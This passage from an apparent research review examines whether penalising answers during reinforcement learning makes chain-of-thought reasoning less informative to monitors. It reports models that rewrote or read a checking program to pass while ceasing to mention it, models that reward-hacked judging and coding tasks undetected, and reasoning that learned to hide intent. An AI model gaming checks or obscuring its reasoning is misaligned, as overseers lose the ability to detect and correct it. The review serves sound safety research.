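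Cosines near zero are harder to interpret because they can accompany either harm or benefit. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports an average cosine of −0.0002 between the gradients for hardness and electrical resistivity, even though learning the tasks together harmed performance. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic or coding. The weight changes for different subjects had cosines of about 0.00001, yet training on mathematics alone raised accuracy in science from 34.9 to 42.5 percent.

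Zhu and colleagues attribute the lack of interference between subjects to the tiny cosines. But the science result shows that one update can be nearly perpendicular to another and still have a large effect on the other's task. The effect of mathematics training on science depends on how the mathematics update overlaps with the gradient of science accuracy, which needn't resemble the weight change that science training eventually produces. Likewise, to measure spillover, the penalty's gradient should be compared with $h$, the gradient of the property of interest, rather than with the gradient of whatever the reasoning is being trained to do.

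### Comparing reasoning steps with answers

The closest existing work compares the gradient for each step of a chain of thought with the gradient for the answer. In *GRACE*, which appeared in May 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to choose the most useful examples from a large collection of worked solutions. For a solution with several reasoning steps, let $L_k$ be the model's average loss in predicting the tokens of step $k$, and $L_{\text{ans}}$ its average loss on the answer. GRACE's main score is

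$$A_k = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_k,\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{ans}}\big).$$

If $A_k$ is positive, a small update that teaches the model to write the step also makes the given answer more likely. GRACE gives this score a weight of 70 percent and combines it with a similar cosine between the step and the steps before it. It then averages the combined score over each solution's steps and keeps the solutions with the highest averages.

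Computing a full gradient for every step of every solution would be very expensive, so Li and colleagues use a proxy based on the last layer's feature vector, which the output matrix $W$ turns into next-token scores. The gradient of a token's loss with respect to this vector is

$$u_t = W(p_t - y_t),$$

where $p_t$ contains the predicted probabilities and $y_t$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The proxy averages $u_t$ over the step and over the answer, and takes the cosine between the two averages. This requires only one forward pass through the network and no backward pass.

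The proxy leaves out the part that matters most for spillover. Setting aside the output matrix, the exact inner product between the gradients for tokens $t$ and $t'$ is

$$u_t^\top \big(J_t J_{t'}^\top\big)\, u_{t'}.$$

Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each weight affects each entry of the feature vector at token $t$. The product $J_t J_{t'}^\top$ describes how a weight change that moves the features at token $t'$ would move those at token $t$. The proxy in effect replaces this product with the identity matrix, as if every pair of tokens shared weights in the same simple way.

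In a Mind+Face design, the two models share no weights, so the exact inner product is zero. But the proxy depends only on the predictions, the correct tokens and the output matrix, so if the two models began as identical copies, it would give the same value as for a single model. The proxy therefore can't show whether separating the weights would help.

GRACE worked well as a way of choosing data. Li and colleagues used it to select solutions to mathematical problems for training Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that takes images and text. With the best-scoring 20 percent of the solutions, the model reached 108.8 percent of its full-data performance, averaged over ten scores. With the best-scoring 5 percent, it reached 100.2 percent. A random 20 percent also beat the full data, at 101.4 percent, and the best rival method reached 102.6 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that training on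 all the data made the model forget some general skills. More than half of GRACE's 8.8-point gain comes from two of the ten scores, both from the same mathematics benchmark.

The comparison with the answer mattered to this result, since performance fell to 97.5 percent without it. But when Li and colleagues replaced the proxy with compressed versions of the actual weight gradients, performance was 98.3 percent, worse than with random selection. Compression may have added noise, or the proxy may pick out good solutions for reasons unrelated to shared weights. Either way, GRACE's success at choosing data isn't evidence that its cosines accurately measure the effect of shared weights.

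Even exact GRACE cosines would concern a different objective from an output penalty. GRACE measures imitation loss, which pushes a model towards every token of a given solution, while a penalty pushes it away from one feature of answers it wrote itself. For example, a step and an answer may have a high cosine because both use algebraic notation, but that has no bearing on what happens when training penalizes the word "wait".

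Zhu and colleagues' analysis gives another reason to be cautious about cosines between imitation gradients. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group of responses, so any gradient component that all the responses share cancels out. Imitation has no such cancellation, so its cosines may be large because of a common style or format that would hardly affect a GRPO update. Li and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

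### The measurement that is missing

No published study appears to have compared the weight gradients of reasoning tokens with those of answer tokens under an output penalty, either for a whole network or layer by layer. Li and colleagues came close with their compressed gradients, but they report only how well the selected data worked, not the cosines. *GradCuit* (2026) finds the strongest gradients at words such as "because" and "therefore", but these gradients are for temporary internal states that the method adjusts while the model works on a problem, with the weights fixed. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) compares a model's solutions with an expert's during reinforcement learning, but uses only gradients for the output matrix because calculating the full gradient for every response would take too much computation.

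A one-off measurement would be much cheaper than computing gradients throughout training. An experimenter could sample several responses to each of a few hundred questions, and mark which answers have the punished feature and which chains of thought have the property of interest. The penalty's gradient over the answer tokens gives $g_o$. The same policy-gradient identity gives $h$:

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[(m(c) - M)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q)\big],$$

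where $m(c)$ is 1 if the chain of thought has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and $M$ is the average of $m(c)$. The two estimates should use the same questions, given Zhang and Cheng's findings, but different responses, so that chance features of one response don't affect both.

Independent noise makes estimated gradients longer, which shrinks the cosine between them, but it doesn't bias their inner product, which is also the quantity in the formula for spillover. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared gradients from 200 training examples with gradients from 1,000 and found an average cosine of 0.847. If two gradients each had that much independent noise, the measured cosine between them would be about 28 percent too small. Gradients computed from rewards are probably even noisier. Storage is less of a problem, since the same paper found that keeping only a fifth of the gradient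 entries gave almost the same cosines.

Measuring the overlap separately for each layer would show where it lies. This is practical, since *Grad Detect* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, already computes a gradient cosine for every layer. Unlike the cosines, the layers' inner products also add up to the total. A single overall figure can hide conflicts at individual weights. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), gradients for different phrasings of a task always had positive cosines, even though they often pushed individual weights in opposite directions. If most of the overlap between $h$ and $g_o$ is in a few layers, giving the reasoning and the answer separate copies of just those layers might remove most of the parametric spillover.

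The answer's gradient also flows through the network's processing of the reasoning, because the attention layers that help generate the answer read internal states computed at the reasoning tokens. *ChainSearch* (2026) describes a four-layer model in which the answer's loss has a gradient with respect to earlier tokens' states in the first three layers, because later attention layers carry their effects forward, but zero gradient in the last layer. A penalty on the answer can therefore change how the model processes its reasoning, and the same processing helps produce the next reasoning token. GRACE's proxy omits this contribution because it uses only each token's own final features. An experimenter could estimate the contribution by blocking the gradient through the reasoning tokens' states and measuring how much $h \cdot g_o$ changes.

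Two controls would help interpret the numbers. The inner product between two independent estimates of the same gradient would show how much of the estimate is signal rather than noise. Comparing $g_o$ with the gradient of an unrelated property of the reasoning, such as how often it uses semicolons, would show whether the penalty affects the property of interest in particular or the reasoning in general. A lookahead step with the actual optimizer would test the prediction for one update. For a whole run, the experimenter could repeat the measurement, perhaps every ten steps, and compare the summed predictions with the difference in the property between models trained with and without the penalty. The sum would have to include $h \cdot g_c$ if the reasoning tokens also received the penalty.

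## Controlled experiments that reward only the answer

Several groups have trained models with a reward on the answer alone and then examined the reasoning. These experiments show whether the reasoning text changes, but they don't reveal the gradients. The results appear to conflict. Penalizing a word in answers can also remove it from the reasoning, yet a faulty reward can completely change a model's answers while its reasoning is still about the task as stated in the prompt.

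### A penalty on a word or a topic

The most direct test of spillover comes from a research note of July 2025. Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. In some runs they also subtracted a penalty for using a certain word in the answer:

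$$\min(a n,\, b),$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $a$ is the cost of each use and $b$ is the maximum penalty. The reward never depended on the reasoning.

In one puzzle, the model reads which objects activate a detector and predicts whether a new object will. It reasons first, then gives its prediction with a brief explanation. The penalized word was "detector", which also appears in the prompt. Across many runs, the penalty clearly reduced the word's frequency in both the reasoning and the answers. In one run, which the researchers label as cherry-picked, the word disappeared from the reasoning, while it stayed frequent in a run without the penalty.

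In another task, the model used a computer terminal to find the size of the largest island in a grid of 0s and 1s and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had altered the target number so that the program always rejected the true size. The model could pass only by changing the program or by reading the target, which the program stored under the name "ground truth". When the researchers penalized "ground truth" in the answers, the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning, and the pass rate did not fall. The model usually called the number "the answer" in its reasoning instead, so a reader could probably still tell where it came from.

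Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper on monitorability, commented that a penalty on a single word might just lower the weights in the output matrix that control that word's score. Tomihari's analysis predicts this effect, which would make the word rarer everywhere without changing what the model reasons about. Korbak added that lowering those weights wouldn't work for more complicated changes.

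A third experiment tests this explanation with a penalty that did not depend on any particular word. A second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, set the penalty after reading the model's explanations of its terminal commands, but not the commands or the reasoning. It penalized explanations that left no doubt that the model was reading the checking program. The researchers also used this judge to score the reasoning, without penalizing it. During training, the penalty score fell for both the answers and the reasoning. Early in training, the reasoning mentioned that the model had read the program. Later, it tended to work through the grid again without mentioning the program.

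The penalized runs had an average pass rate of 82.6 percent after 10,000 episodes (attempts at the task), 11 percentage points below the runs without the penalty. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, read the results as showing that the reasoning's penalty score fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13, and did not find them very alarming. He suggested that such penalties might make models less competitive, or might really reduce the bad behaviour. Luke Marks replied that one model he had trained for 40,000 episodes had a penalty score of 0.05 for its reasoning and a pass rate of 87 percent.

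That is a single run, and Marks was reluctant to conclude much from it about competitiveness. But it counts against the idea that the penalty mainly reduced the behaviour. An honest solution could not pass, so the model was still reading or changing the program in the 87 percent of attempts that passed, though it now rarely mentioned doing so.

Shah also doubted that the result would generalize, because the model needed little or no reasoning to cheat and could earn the task reward only by cheating. There was only one such task, so the model could learn habits specific to it. The judge scored the model's explanations of its own steps, which Shah considered about as close as one can get to scoring the reasoning without looking at it. Marks agreed with these caveats. When Shah asked whether the researchers had tried many set-ups before one worked, Marks said the two penalized words were the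 first they had tried, though he had needed several attempts to write instructions for the judge that gave a reasonable penalty.

The most important of these limits is probably that the task is easy. A model that can read a number from a file without discussing it can stop mentioning the file and still earn the reward for passing. The note is good evidence that output penalties can remove habitual text from a chain of thought, but it provides little evidence about calculations that the model must write down to get the right answer.

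### A faulty reward for the answer

Yan and Hewitt cite the same group's later paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, for the concern that reasoning may become uninformative simply because the model that writes it also writes the graded answer. In their own experiments, from October 2026, Yan and Hewitt studied a different problem by rewarding the wrong behaviour instead of penalising wording.

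The experiments used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. On each of three tasks, one copy of each model learned from a correct reward and another from a faulty one.

- **Word limit:** the prompt sets a maximum length, and the faulty reward pays only for longer answers.
- **Judging:** the model scores two responses that people had rated as equally good, one written by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model. The prompt asks for a fair judgement, but the faulty reward favours a score of 0.9 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude.
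- **Coding:** the prompt asks for a program that passes every test, and the faulty reward pays only for programs that pass some tests and fail others.

A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. On average, the models trained on faulty rewards showed the faulty behaviour in 87 percent of their responses, compared with 5 percent for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18 percent of the cases.

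| Task | Faulty behaviour, correct reward | Faulty behaviour, faulty reward | Monitorability | Monitorability after description training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The figures are averages over the three models, and the last column is for a remedy described below. The monitorability score has the same form as that of Guan and colleagues. Here, the monitor should flag the models trained on faulty rewards and not the controls. On judging and coding, it scored below the 0.25 that a coin flip would get, mainly because it rarely flagged anything.

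On the judging task, the reasoning rarely discussed a preference for Gemini, so GPT-5.6 Luna caught no more cases than a much weaker monitor. On coding, the results differed greatly between runs of the same model. In some runs, the gpt-oss models' reasoning included a draft of the program that the monitor could check for errors, while in others it shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

The faulty rewards changed the reasoning, but seldom in a way that the monitor could detect. Yan and Hewitt gave the trained models' chains of thought to the original, untrained models, which then wrote the answers. On the word-limit task, these answers exceeded the limit in 85 to 93 percent of cases, although the researchers had set the limit so that only about 10 percent of each model's ordinary responses would exceed it. The trained models' reasoning often listed many topics to cover, which leads to longer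 answers.

We would expect this kind of change from the conditional route. Training favours reasoning that tends to come before rewarded answers, whether or not it states a plan to break the limit. A list of twenty topics can raise the reward as much as a statement that the answer should be too long, but a reader learns much less from the list. Answers that don't depend on the reasoning can't fully explain the lack of stated plans, because the reasoning alone was enough to make an untrained model write too much.

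On judging, the untrained models copied the bias in 75 to 93 percent of cases, largely because the reasoning often ended with the biased scores. On coding, they wrote programs with the rewarded flaw in only 26 to 36 percent of cases. The trained coding models wrote such programs about twice as often, which suggests that much of what they learned was in how they wrote the answer.

Yan and Hewitt left the word limit out of the prompt to test whether the reasoning would be more revealing if the prompt didn't contradict the reward. The average monitorability score on that task fell from 0.32 to 0.23. The score rose for gpt-oss-120b, which listed even more topics, and fell for the other two models. The problem can therefore occur without the contradiction.

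*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports similar behaviour in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized reasoning model. One reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusional idea if the conversation history showed that the user trusted AI, and correcting the idea if the user was sceptical. The trained model's reasoning rarely explained why it treated the two kinds of user differently. On all three tasks, models that often exploited the reward described the strategy inconsistently in their reasoning, and usually only in passing. Biddulph and Carroll chose strategies that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so whether the model mentioned them depended on habit.

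Another of their tasks resembles an output penalty. The model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticize its own solution. The grader read the criticism and could mark links as invalid because of it, so self-criticism tended to lower the reward. Biddulph and Carroll checked whether the reasoning stated an intention to avoid criticism, but they did not count how often the reasoning itself criticized the solution, which is needed to detect spillover.

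In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning for accuracy often made the reasoning of models that take both images and text less consistent with their final answers. So a mismatch between reasoning and answer doesn't by itself indicate that training used a penalty or a faulty reward.

### Teaching a model to state what its reward favours

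Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the reasoning more informative without knowing in advance what was wrong with the reward. Their method, reward description training, requires two training runs.

During the first run, the researchers saved the model's responses to 50 extra questions at regular intervals, along with the rewards. They picked the five questions whose rewards varied most, showed the responses to another language model and asked it for eight descriptions of what the reward seemed to favour. They then put each description in an untrained model's prompt and kept the one that raised the reward most. For Nemotron on the word-limit task, the chosen description was that answers over 1,351 words earn a high reward, which was correct.

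They then trained a fresh copy of the model. For half the responses to each question, they included the description in the prompt, which led the model to discuss the reward in its reasoning. When updating the weights, they removed the description, so that the model learned to produce this reasoning from the ordinary prompt.

The other half of the responses had no description. Yan and Hewitt added this half because early experiments had failed without it. In those experiments, nearly every chain of thought discussed the reward, whether the response earned a high or low one, so training didn't favour the discussion. In the mixed group, responses that discuss the reward tend to earn more than responses that don't. The method thus deliberately uses the conditional route, by ensuring that informative reasoning leads to better-rewarded answers.

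The monitor caught 85 percent of cases, up from 18 percent. The monitorability score in the table rose by 0.42 on average, from 0.17 to 0.59. A stricter score, which also penalizes the monitor for flagging a harmless response from a model with a faulty reward, rose by 0.24, from 0.13 to 0.37. Much of the difference between these two gains comes from coding, where a model might plan to write a faulty program and then fail every test. Yan and Hewitt don't count that as the rewarded behaviour, so the stricter score counts flagging the plan as an error.

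The method had side effects. After description training on the word-limit task, gpt-oss-120b exceeded the limit in 45 percent of cases instead of 100, and its monitorability did not improve. The monitor also wrongly flagged correctly trained models more often, most of all on the judging task. There, the correct reward was described as favouring a near-tie regardless of quality, and the monitor often flagged models that repeated this in their reasoning.

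### Why the word disappeared but the stated task stayed

Marks and colleagues found that reasoning changed along with the answers, while Yan and Hewitt found that it mostly kept to the task in the prompt. Their experiments differ in many ways, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain, but the results disagree less than they seem to. In both cases, the reasoning after training contained little mention of something the model was doing. Qwen3-4B mentioned the checking program before training and then stopped. The models on the word-limit task had not been planning to exceed the limit before training, and training didn't make them state such a plan.

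Training can probably remove a remark more easily than it can introduce one. A penalty on a common word has plenty of examples to act on from the start. Reinforcement learning can add a new kind of remark only if the model sometimes writes it by chance, and a model that has just read a word limit will rarely write that it intends to ignore the limit. Description training worked because it supplied examples of such remarks.

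The kind of text being scored may also matter. Marks and colleagues penalized short explanations in ordinary prose, which resemble reasoning. Yan and Hewitt's rewards depended on the length of an answer, two numbers, or whether a program passed its tests. Weight changes that lengthen an answer don't necessarily make the reasoning more likely to announce a long answer. In the earlier formula, the inner product $h \cdot g_o$ could be large for the explanations and close to zero for the length.

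Model size is another possible reason. Korbak expected spillover to weaken in larger models and in models trained more on reasoning, because they might separate reasoning from answers more sharply. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion weights, and gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion. But Marks and colleagues tested only one model, and Yan and Hewitt didn't penalize wording, so neither experiment tests the prediction. Guan and colleagues found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning in frontier models, but they didn't isolate the effect of an output penalty.

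The prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference. It mentioned the detector in one experiment and the word limit in the other, but only mentions of the detector disappeared from the reasoning.

Neither experiment measures how much of the effect is parametric. In the main runs of both, the same weights produced the reasoning and the answer, and the answer's reward also credited the reasoning, so the effect could have come through either the parametric or the conditional route. Marks and colleagues also tried separate models for reasoning and answering, which sometimes preserved the penalized word but left the conditional route in place. Yan and Hewitt trained their controls with a different reward rather than none, so their comparison also includes the effects of the correct reward. Isolating the parametric route would require both shared weights and credit masking.

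### Fine-tuning on answers alone

Supervised fine-tuning can come close to rewarding only the answer. The trainer supplies a written answer to each question and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. If the loss covers only the answer's tokens, the gradient does not directly reward or punish any reasoning, so any change in the reasoning must come through the shared weights.

In an early study of this kind, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical and common-sense questions without reasoning steps. They included reasoning steps when training on mathematics, because training on answers alone hadn't improved accuracy. After fine-tuning, the models had to be prompted to reason step by step because they predate modern reasoning models. All three became less accurate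 on grade-school mathematics when prompted this way.

Llama's reasoning suffered more than GPT-4's. In one example, the original model discussed a patient's contact lenses and possible infections. After fine-tuning, it repeated step after step that the patient had eye pain and that this was serious. To test how much the answers depended on the reasoning, Lobo and colleagues cut the chain of thought short or replaced its end with filler. After training on the medical and common-sense questions, Llama generally kept the same final answer more often when its reasoning was altered, so its answers depended less on that reasoning. Training on answers can thus weaken the link between reasoning and answers that conditional spillover relies on.

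In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (May 2026), Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang trained four modern reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate chain of thought. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank addition to the frozen weights, which each model uses for both reasoning and answers. They then measured how often each model produced valid reasoning, meaning a chain of thought that was complete, not empty and clearly separated from the answer.

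Two of the set-ups used the same training text, with an empty reasoning section before each answer. In one, the loss included the empty section, so training directly taught the model to leave it empty. In the other, the loss included only the answer. The table gives the percentage of responses with valid reasoning on chemistry and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Chemistry: before | Empty section in loss | Answer only | GSM8K: before | Empty section in loss | Answer only |
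|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 0 | 83 | 98 | 60 | 100 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73 | 0 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57 | 71 | 54 | 94 | 100 | 99 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84 | 62 | 71 | 100 | 80 | 53 |

When the loss included the empty reasoning section, Qwen3-8B stopped reasoning about chemistry entirely, while its accuracy rose from 29 to 54 percent. When Twist and colleagues removed only that section from the loss, the model still produced valid reasoning 81 percent of the time. The collapse therefore came almost entirely from training directly on the missing reasoning rather than from learning the answers. The larger Qwen3-14B also collapsed.

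Other researchers may encounter the same problem without setting out to study it. *GRADE* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI tutors, reports that when the researchers switched on reasoning in a model they had fine-tuned without it, the reasoning section was empty and one score fell from 0.72 to 0.22.

The answer-only columns are the closest available evidence on the parametric route alone. For three of the models, training on answers had little effect on how often valid reasoning appeared, given margins of error of about six or seven points on the chemistry results. But Olmo-3-7B's rate of valid reasoning on GSM8K fell by almost half, even though the training questions were about chemistry and the loss never included the reasoning. All the failures were incomplete chains of thought. Twist and colleagues checked the cause of such GSM8K failures in other training set-ups, and found that most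 occurred because the model ended its response in the middle of the reasoning, rather than because it ran out of space.

A possible explanation is that training on answers, which end with a stop token, made that token more likely in the reasoning too. This would be parametric spillover of a single token, much like the disappearance of "detector". It can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo did even worse after training on examples that included another model's complete reasoning. Twist and colleagues suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may be the cause, but they didn't test this.

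Valid reasoning can also lead to correct answers less often after answer-only training. After this training, Llama-R1-8B gave valid reasoning on 99 percent of the GSM8K problems, but 78 percent of those responses had correct answers, compared with 89 percent before. Either the reasoning had become worse or the model had become worse at using it.

These experiments differ from training with an output penalty in ways that could make spillover look either smaller or larger. The models learned to write an answer after an empty reasoning section, which rarely happens when they reason normally. They also imitated answers that someone else had written, and the training did not penalize any particular feature. Most importantly, whether the reasoning remains valid is a very coarse measure, because a model could keep producing complete chains of thought while a word, or every mention of a checking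 program, disappeared from them.

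## Observations from large training runs

Companies train their deployed models on many kinds of task at once, with many different rewards, and for far longer than in the controlled experiments. If spillover is important at that scale, reasoning might become less informative as training goes on. Developers have looked for this, and until 2026 they mostly didn't find it. But their measurements can't separate spillover from the other effects of training.

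### What developers let graders read

The usual precaution is to hide the reasoning from whatever scores the response. DeepSeek took this precaution for R1's helpfulness reward but not for its harmlessness reward. According to Guan and colleagues, reinforcement learning at OpenAI applies no direct pressure to the style or content of the reasoning. They call this separation porous, partly because pressure on the final answer can also affect the reasoning. OpenAI's safety training has also included deliberative alignment, which has one round of selecting responses based on the content of their reasoning.

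Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar policy. Anthropic aims not to supervise the model's reasoning, but in many cases training penalizes overt misbehaviour outside the reasoning. Anthropic also added training environments that penalize the model for expanding its own access or working around obstacles destructively. These penalties could also affect the reasoning.

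Other developers disclose less. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a LessWrong post, says that Qwen3's developers didn't specify whether their preference training scored only outputs or also the reasoning. Marks and colleagues started their controlled experiments from Qwen3-4B, so preference training may already have put direct pressure on the model's reasoning before they added a penalty.

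All these rules restrict what a grader reads, not which tokens or weights the resulting score changes.

### Monitorability during reinforcement learning

To check a monitor's verdicts, researchers need to know what the model did. Guan and colleagues find this out in three ways. In an intervention evaluation, they add something to the prompt, such as a hint that a Stanford professor chose answer D, and ask the monitor whether the addition influenced the model. In a process evaluation, they use problems with only a few known routes to the solution. If a model correctly works out the speed of a muon, for instance, its reasoning should mention time dilation or an equivalent principle. In an outcome-property evaluation, they infer the behaviour from the result. If code passes tests that no legitimate program could pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this in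 the reasoning.

A complication in intervention evaluations is that the model might have chosen D without the hint. Suppose it chooses D 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71 percent of the D answers, and Guan and colleagues treat a monitor that flags this share as fully sensitive. But if the model follows the hint 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint causes 94 percent of the D answers. The monitor could miss a quarter of the answers caused by the hint and still count as fully sensitive. The score is therefore better at detecting a large loss of information than a small one.

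Guan and colleagues applied these evaluations to successive checkpoints of two large reinforcement learning runs that trained early versions of OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then stayed mostly level, except for a notable drop midway through the Codex Max run. Monitorability largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning.

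For o3, three of the simpler evaluations showed notable declines. Two of them probably declined only because the model had begun to reason more briefly. In the third, which tested whether the model would deliberately underperform, the intervention had almost stopped affecting its answers, so the score was mostly noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released a filtering method that makes such estimates more robust.

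These comparisons use checkpoints from the same run, not a separate run trained without the reward in question, so spillover could be substantial even if monitorability never falls. If longer reasoning raised the monitorability score by 0.10 and spillover lowered it by 0.05, the graph would show only a gain of 0.05.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether their evaluations would detect deliberate damage to monitorability. They trained models the size of o4-mini with rewards that acted directly on the reasoning. In one run, they rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, at first because the reasoning became much shorter, and later because some of it consisted of filler words such as "Weasel".

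Another run penalized reasoning that mentioned any of three topics, including cheating on tests. Of 13 evaluations, only the one on impossible coding tasks showed a decline, which was small. The researchers suspect that the topics rarely came up during training, so the penalty rarely applied.

An output penalty in a real training run would probably be closer to the second case, since it would target something specific and might affect the reasoning just as specifically. If the penalty lowered one of 13 scores by 0.2, the average would fall by only about 0.015. A flat average is therefore good evidence against a general collapse of the reasoning, but weak evidence about any particular kind of remark.

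### How much monitorability changes without a penalty

The early rise in monitorability also appears in small models. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026, ICML), Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 800 steps on different mixtures of data, with a reward that covered only correctness and format. The table shows the rise in monitorability score, averaged over both models and three test areas.

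| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, but the table somewhat overstates this. The early figure compares the best checkpoint with a single starting score, so it would tend to be positive even if the scores only fluctuated at random. The later figure is measured against that early peak, which is harder to beat.

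The choice of training data had a large effect on monitorability. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone slightly reduced its monitorability on science and significantly reduced it on code. Instruction-following data helped most consistently. When Xiong and colleagues trained on the other kinds of data for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600, the peak score was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model. Without instruction-following data, the peaks were 0.54 and 0.42, though those runs were also 400 steps shorter.

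This result is relevant to spillover because instruction-following rewards often depend on wording or format, such as whether the answer avoids a certain word. Rewarding the wording of answers evidently doesn't always make reasoning less informative. But the prompt states these constraints, which gives the model a reason to discuss them in its reasoning. It has no such reason to discuss a penalty it encounters only through training.

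Other ordinary training choices also affected monitorability. For the smaller model, raising the maximum response length during mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. (Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but they varied how long a trained model reasons, not the limit during training.) Training on hard problems instead of easy ones lowered average monitorability from 0.39 to 0.21. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved hard problems too rarely to develop consistent patterns of reasoning.

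Monitorability differed by 0.1 or more between these runs, even though none of them included an output penalty. Without a comparison run, a company therefore can't attribute a change of that size in its own training run to spillover. A rise of that size also doesn't show that spillover is absent.

The rise in monitorability also may not mean that answers depend more on the reasoning. Monitorability tended to be higher at checkpoints where the answer attended more to the prompt and less to the reasoning. Most of the tests work by changing the prompt, so a model might score well by discussing the prompt closely, even if its answer hardly depends on that discussion. To check, Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion of the reasoning and measured whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed well with the monitorability scores on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for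 the smaller model.

### Accidental exposure of reasoning to graders

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had mistakenly shown some of their graders the models' reasoning. Because these mistakes put direct pressure on the reasoning in a known share of training, they are a useful comparison for spillover.

OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the grader that was accidentally given the chain of thought scored 1.5 percent of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task) used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that detects when graders are given the chain of thought and running it on past training runs.

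OpenAI then checked for damage and found that showing the reasoning to the affected graders had no easily measured effect on their scores. Monitorability, measured by Guan and colleagues' method, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the exposure had made no difference to Instant's monitorability score.

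Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of its concern about the incident. To explain the rest, the reviewer described a hypothetical model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories and gets a lower score each time. That would be about 15 in every million trajectories overall (the review gives ten times as many, apparently an arithmetic slip). Over a long enough run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goals without any change in its monitorability score, because no evaluation covers them. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the exposure had suppressed such remarks.

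The dose is only partly known. It depends on how often the grader saw the reasoning and how much that changed the score. OpenAI's comparison can't rule out a change in 1 percent of scores, because graders that never saw the reasoning might disagree with one another more often than that when their instructions differ slightly. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed, 1 percent of 1.5 percent of it would be 1.5 billion tokens.

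If an average episode had 10,000 tokens, this would be 150,000 episodes in which the reasoning affected the score. Marks and colleagues trained their model with an output penalty for 10,000 episodes, and this changed what it wrote in its reasoning. Their episodes all came from one simple task, so the comparison is very loose, but it shows that a small percentage of a huge run can be a lot of training.

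OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. This did not change various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but rare remarks about a model's own goals might respond at a different rate. The amount of optimization pressure can also change the kind of effect. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers added a reasoning monitor to the reward. With little optimization, the agents became more capable and better behaved, but with too much they learned to hide their intent.

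A technical error at Anthropic gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all of them in computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the code included preference models. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

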